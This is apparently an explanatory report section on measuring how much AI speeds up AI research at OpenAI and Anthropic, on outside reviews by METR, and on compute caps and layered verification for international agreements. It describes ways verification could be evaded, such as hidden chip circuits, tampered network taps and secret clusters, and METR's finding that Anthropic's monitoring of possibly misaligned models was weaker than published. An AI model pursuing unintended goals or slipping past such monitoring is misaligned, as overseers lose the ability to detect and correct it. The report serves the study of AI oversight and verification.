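OpenAI's November 2026 disclosure, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, groups its indicators into inputs (such as how much researchers use AI agents and where they spend their time), process (measures of research activity and what researchers think of using AI) and outputs (code, experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch index). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports some of the figures:

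| Indicator at OpenAI | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished without help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finished without help | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | About $1,480 (September) | $2,400 |
| The same for the heaviest tenth of users (90th percentile) | About $11,200 (September) | $23,000 |

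The first two rows come closest to measuring the share of research that is automated, but researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Agents' success rates also ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Spending is easier to count, but it also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, which makes it harder to interpret. The median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of the team's compute to keep the agents, which is an attempt to compare the value of agents and compute.

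An increase in code output can overstate the increase in research speed. Kwa, a METR researcher, analyses how faster coding affects research when coding is only part of the job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding would only double the number of projects, because the other work on each would take as long as before.

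Compute for experiments may be the next bottleneck, since both researchers and AI agents need chips to test their ideas. This makes the share of a company's chips running experiments a useful indicator. Unlike staff survey answers, that share could be partly checked against the chip and network records described in earlier sections. A rising share would suggest that the company had more ideas worth testing or was putting more of its budget into research.

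The most direct way to detect an acceleration is to measure the pace of progress, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes doing this with the statistical method behind the Epoch index. METR used AECI to look for an acceleration inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It found that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

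METR guessed, without decisive evidence, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including every developer's models gave an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

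Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, it has to rise 2.5-fold.
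2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If both matter equally and experiments do not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra takes a gain of two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more, perhaps ten times.

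In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated up to 12 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR largely discounted those answers and the second step depends heavily on the weight it assumes for labour. If that weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress would take about 39 times the labour.

### What laboratories disclose

Companies have voluntarily published much of this information. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures on code and experiments, and that people still set the priorities. Fortune (2026) noted that the company also admitted it did not yet know how to reach full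 recursive self-improvement safely.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated once capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor had passed two. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it didn't tell readers how close the figure was to two.

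Anthropic later wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. A threshold of two is hard to apply when the measurement's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic also decides when it has met the threshold, even though it is the company that has to act on the result.

OpenAI has proposed that all leading laboratories publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. These indicators would be more useful if the laboratories first agreed on definitions, because Anthropic and OpenAI each have a private version of the Epoch index and their scores may not be comparable. The EU and California require developers to assess risks (see the section on reporting thresholds), but neither prescribes a common measure of how fast capabilities advance or how much research AI does. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic's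 evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

### Getting the evidence from inside

A verifier has four main ways to learn about models and research that the public cannot see.

| Method | What it adds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer self-reports | Data on every internal model and on daily research | The developer chooses the measures and the wording |
| Outside testing of internal models | Scores the developer did not produce | Testers may get the wrong version, too little time or weak tools |
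| Testing at set points during training | Warning before the model is finished | Unfinished models can look weaker than the final one |
| Staff interviews | Context, disagreements and leads to follow | People judge their own productivity badly |

A count of compute can be used to schedule tests during training. For a run of 6×10^25 FLOP, the parties could agree to test saved copies of the model at 1, 2 and 4×10^25 FLOP, and the hardware records would show when each test was due. A developer could not delay a test by postponing the release. But later reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability with little compute, so testers would need to schedule more tests after pre-training, or do some quick post-training on each copy before testing it.

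In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. Interviews that let an outsider ask follow-up questions are more informative than surveys. METR held about fifteen in its autumn assessment and learned that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was contributing.

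METR's reviews are the best evidence of what an outsider can establish with partial access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged afterwards that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the risks from their internal agents.

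In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It did not credit the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR also had access to private material, including examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, and concluded from those examples that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

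METR could not confirm that the models were aligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a problem for pacing because the reassurance rested on the models' limited capabilities, and capabilities were advancing quickly. A finding about July's models could be out of date within one or two doublings of the time horizon.

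METR had far more access for its autumn assessment of research speed. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data on training compute, internal benchmark scores and forecasts. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. In a companion review of the section on automated research, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

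Anthropic could decline METR's requests and remove anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers know METR's conclusion and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. A regulator with legal powers could read the full version, but a rival state would have to accept METR's word or negotiate its own access.

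## Combining the tools to cap or slow training

A rule to slow AI development has to specify what quantity it limits, such as the compute in a training run or the number of chips in a cluster. The choice of quantity determines which of the tools described so far a verifier needs and what developers can still do without breaking the rule.

### What a rule can limit

| Lever | What the verifier has to check | What it leaves open |
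|---|---|---|
| Cap on each training run | The compute of every run, including runs split into parts | Any number of runs just below the cap |
| Cap on cluster speed | How many chips work together | Very long runs |
| Yearly compute allowance | Every chip the developer owns or rents | How the developer divides the allowance |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | What each part of the company's compute is doing | Growth in the total |
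| Licence before training | That the run matches the application | Whatever the licensing body approves |
| Pause at a capability trigger | Test results for internal models | All progress up to the trigger |
| Limit on chip production | The output of a few factories | The chips that already exist |

A cap on the compute used in each training run limits the size of a model but not the amount of research a company does. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.26×10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 126 runs of 10^25 FLOP. A company with that many chips could obey a cap of 10^25 FLOP per run and still test many ideas for better algorithms.

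A yearly allowance of 10^26 FLOP would let the same company do ten such runs, but the verifier would have to distinguish training from work for customers. The parties would also have to decide whether unused allowance carries over. If it does, a company could save for five years and then spend 5×10^26 FLOP on one model, so the allowance would also need a cap on each run.

Limits on chip production work slowly. At the same utilisation, the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could perform 2.5×10^29 FLOP a year, enough for 250 runs of 10^27 FLOP. If chip production halted completely, training would stop growing but could continue on existing chips.

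*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these tools and compares them to a tax system. Licences act in advance, like payroll tax that employers withhold before paying wages, while inspections act afterwards, like an audit. The paper proposes using capability tests to adjust the compute cap whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. It rejects them as the trigger for a pause, because tests cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

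The AI Futures Project would start with domestic rules. Its August 2026 plan gives the US government four options, from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research.
3. A rule that only older models may help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
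4. A ceiling on risk, for example less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors making the estimates.

The second option leaves 5 percent of compute for everything else. In Gan's model, a company at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, so this would be a tenfold cut. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. But the amount of compute in a fixed share grows with the total. If a company's total rose 2.5-fold a year, the 5 percent share would, after about two and a half years, equal the amount it originally used for capability research at full speed. The plan therefore has the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

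The third option would have a large effect at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has less than a fifth of the newest model's time horizon. The fourth option's ceiling looks high, since a 1 percent monthly risk adds up to about 11 percent over a year. That option also depends on risk estimates that assessors cannot check against experience.

### Four proposed caps

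The compute limits proposed for an international cap differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found compute limits in four. The four are Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

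| Proposal | Bans runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

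The 10^25 figure is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, while Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as a ban.

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, so developers could not train either model under the agreement, though they could keep using existing models. The agreement would separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

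The limit of 16 chips fits these thresholds. At 40 percent utilisation, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would cross the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, but would take about five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Without this ban, better algorithms would let developers train increasingly capable models with the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, since a researcher can develop an idea without a data centre. For training runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would confirm that developers used only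 approved methods.

In Miotti and colleagues' proposal, the speed limit matters more than the cap of 10^27 FLOP, because the largest permitted cluster, about 10,000 H100s, would reach only 1.26×10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation. Aguirre would allow a cluster ten times as large, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

### A hidden cluster against each cap

Suppose a country signs one of these agreements but keeps 10,000 H100s in a secret building. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 3 days, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^27 in about 8 years. The table gives the times for other sizes.

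| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Stricter caps on training compute are harder to check because breaking them takes fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP within a year takes about 80 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container. At 10^25 FLOP it takes about 800, which would need about as much cooling as a hospital. At 10^27 FLOP it takes about 80,000, which would draw more than 80 megawatts, and satellites would probably find them unless the owner went to great lengths to hide them.

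A stricter cap also gives a cheater a bigger advantage over everyone who complies. After a year, the hidden cluster of 10,000 could have trained a model with 126 times the compute allowed by a cap of 10^24, or 13 times that allowed by a cap of 10^25. Under a cap of 10^27, it would have only an eighth of the compute its rivals could use openly.

But a cap that is easy to check may be too high to prevent the danger. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model, even perfect verification of a 10^27 FLOP cap does not help. The cap also has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7×10^25 after three years. The hidden cluster would need 8 years to reach the original cap but could reach the lower one in 107 days.

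A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP may be a reasonable compromise for now, though none of the four proposals includes one. It would hold training compute close to that of the largest runs of 2025, which is much less ambitious than Scher and colleagues' plan. A verifier would have about 290 days to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s before it exceeded the limit, or about 29 days if the cluster had 100,000.

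### Six layers of verification

No single tool is reliable enough to catch a state determined to break any of these caps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, therefore proposes six layers of verification that fail in different ways, three of which rely on equipment and three on people.

| Layer | What it provides | How it could fail | What might still catch the violation |
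|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Protected logs of each chip's work | A hidden circuit or stolen key | Taps and sensors from other suppliers |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips | Tampering with the tap | Power readings and chip logs |
| Sensors outside the chip, with recomputation | An estimate of compute to compare with declared work | A violation small enough to fit within the margin of error | Taps and chip logs |
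| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small and loyal team | Equipment at known sites |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Staff who lie well | Equipment and intelligence |
| National intelligence | Evidence the host did not choose to share | Good secrecy, or findings other countries cannot check | Informants and inspections |

A state might hide a circuit in its chips that keeps a secret training run out of their logs. The run would still use electricity, so power sensors could show more computation than the declared work explains. A network tap could also record the traffic between the chips. If the state got around both devices, an engineer on the project could still report the run.

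If each of the three human layers had an independent 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance, and all six layers would have a 98 percent chance at the same rate. In practice the layers share weaknesses. A project with few staff is harder to detect through both whistleblowers and interviews, and a manufacturer that tampers with chips might also supply the sensors.

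Extra layers of verification help only if they cover different parts of the problem. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four tasks: confirming that models and outputs came from the declared process, checking that they have the required properties, accounting for all use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. A cheat would exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. If the chance of detection is 98 percent at a declared site and 30 percent at a secret one, a cheat can use the secret site and face only a 30 percent chance of being caught. Finding secret sites depends mostly on informants, intelligence and chip accounting.

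Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to verify activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At 40 percent utilisation, 2,000 H100s perform about 4×10^24 FLOP in two months. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would therefore require verification at a smaller scale.

They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, so they conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system. But the equipment layers can probably be circumvented until much more research is done. For now, the human layers are the most readily available, and their effectiveness depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal those people are.

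### Comparison with nuclear and chemical inspection

Nuclear inspection separates finding a violation from punishing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues would keep the same division for AI. They also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do. Otherwise, a data centre owner could block an inspection and claim to be protecting trade secrets.

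Scher and colleagues propose responding first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupting the project in other ways if those fail. They point out that countries have intervened before to stop violations of arms-control agreements. The time available to respond depends on the cap. Sanctions take months to have an effect, while the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s passes 10^25 FLOP in a month.

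Al Ramiah and colleagues also take as models the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its inspectorate, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls. These arrangements show that states can combine legal rules with technical checks and shared institutions, but not that the technical checks for AI will work. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, whereas governments have paid close attention to large-scale AI only since 2023. AI inspectors would also have to deal with a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a violation, a problem that inspectors of chemical and nuclear sites do not face.

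### What could start first

Ansari finds that the hardware a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and proofs of training, is the least mature. A sensible plan would therefore start with records and people.

| Stage | Tools | What they could support |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chips and records | Compute reports, cloud records, customer checks, chip registries, whistleblower programmes, auditors inside companies | National rules for leading developers |
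| Inspectors and added equipment | Chips gathered at monitored sites, seals, cameras, power sensors, network taps, recomputation | A cap between rivals at declared sites |
| New chips | Secure meters, licences, sealed guarantee processors | The same cap with fewer inspections, or automatic limits |

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start pacing its own AI companies with almost no preparation. That seems right for a temporary pause, because auditors with broad access could notice if a company kept training on thousands of chips. Limiting the share of compute used for training would take more work, because auditors would have to decide what counts as serving customers.

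A deal between rivals needs the second stage. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant controls, developed later, would allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. If the parties could not agree on how to monitor a group of chips, the host would switch them off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. An agreement could therefore start before all the monitoring equipment was ready, although idle chips would be expensive.

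Work on the third stage has to begin years before anyone needs it, and new chips would not help inspectors find old ones in a hidden building. Chip registries are urgent even for governments that do not want a cap today, because each year of untracked sales makes chips harder to find later.

Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Arms control has usually developed this way, and the stages would let governments test verification before their security depended on it.

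### Where companies and governments stand

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that this came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI.

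Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described four levels of international agreement, from the most to the least feasible:

1. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself.
4. Full pacing, or even a pause, with large limits on overall development.

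Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. Unlike a missile cap, which sets a fixed number, a speed limit requires both sides to agree on how to measure progress.

Anthropic also committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. He supports pacing but says that it does not mean stopping and that progress will remain rapid. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that such access remains voluntary and under company control until the commitments are firm and public. Neither company has accepted any of the four compute caps above.

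The Trump administration has favoured light regulation and resisted calls for a slowdown, partly because it does not want to lose ground to China. But at a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though they made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel does not limit either country's training, but it could help the two governments resolve a false alarm from a monitoring system.

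*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to explore the possibilities and limits of joint verification.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that an agreement would reward whoever cheats. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. This makes equal limits more promising than freezing each country's current position.

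Supporters reply that rivals do not need to trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce. Amodei argues that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a fairly fast one gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. The AI Futures Project adds that American limits alone would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. That effect would shrink as China caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

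Those estimates support a modest slowdown better than a long unilateral pause. Whether they support a mutual cap depends on how large a hidden project the verifier could miss and how much the advantage from such a project would matter.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear and chips spread further every year. They also warn that once AI can do much of AI research, limiting training will no longer be enough and governments will have to control inference too. OpenAI's automated research intern and the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic suggest that this point may be close or already past. If so, Scher and colleagues' November 2025 claim that the agreement would be technically sufficient should be reassessed.

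The compute available for training could also build up during a pause. If chip stocks grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year during a two-year pause, developers could use 56 times as much effective compute when it ended as when it began. Limits on chip production and research would reduce the jump, and the parties could raise the cap in steps instead of removing it all at once.

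A country could also leave the agreement and quickly train a dangerous model on chips it already had. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the chips and their supply chain were dismantled. They would keep the chips anyway, so that people could continue to use existing AI, and rely on inspections and enforcement to stop a breakout. This concession to political feasibility might leave other countries only days or weeks to respond.

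Verification could also become a tool of surveillance. Scher and colleagues would track researchers as well as chips, and they warn that without limits on research, even consumer computers could eventually become dangerous. They say monitoring those computers would be undesirable even if it worked. They also note that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, but that does little to justify adding more. Baker and colleagues offer better safeguards. They would monitor only large-scale compute, use methods that keep data confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement built into the hardware.

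People cite the risk of concentrated power both for and against restricting AI development. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that Amodei's plan would let a handful of companies in one country set the rules, with a waiver from antitrust law. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for such a waiver to act on safety. Scher and colleagues argue that unrestricted development is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. But the agreement they propose begins with an executive council of the United States and China, so other countries would also have reason to fear being shut out of its decisions.

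Finally, a slowdown would delay benefits, including new medicines and scientific discoveries. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because they regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. They would let people keep using today's AI and develop safe systems for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars, but these could not do everything a stronger general model could. Someone who puts the risk far lower could reasonably prefer a mild slowdown to a halt lasting decades.
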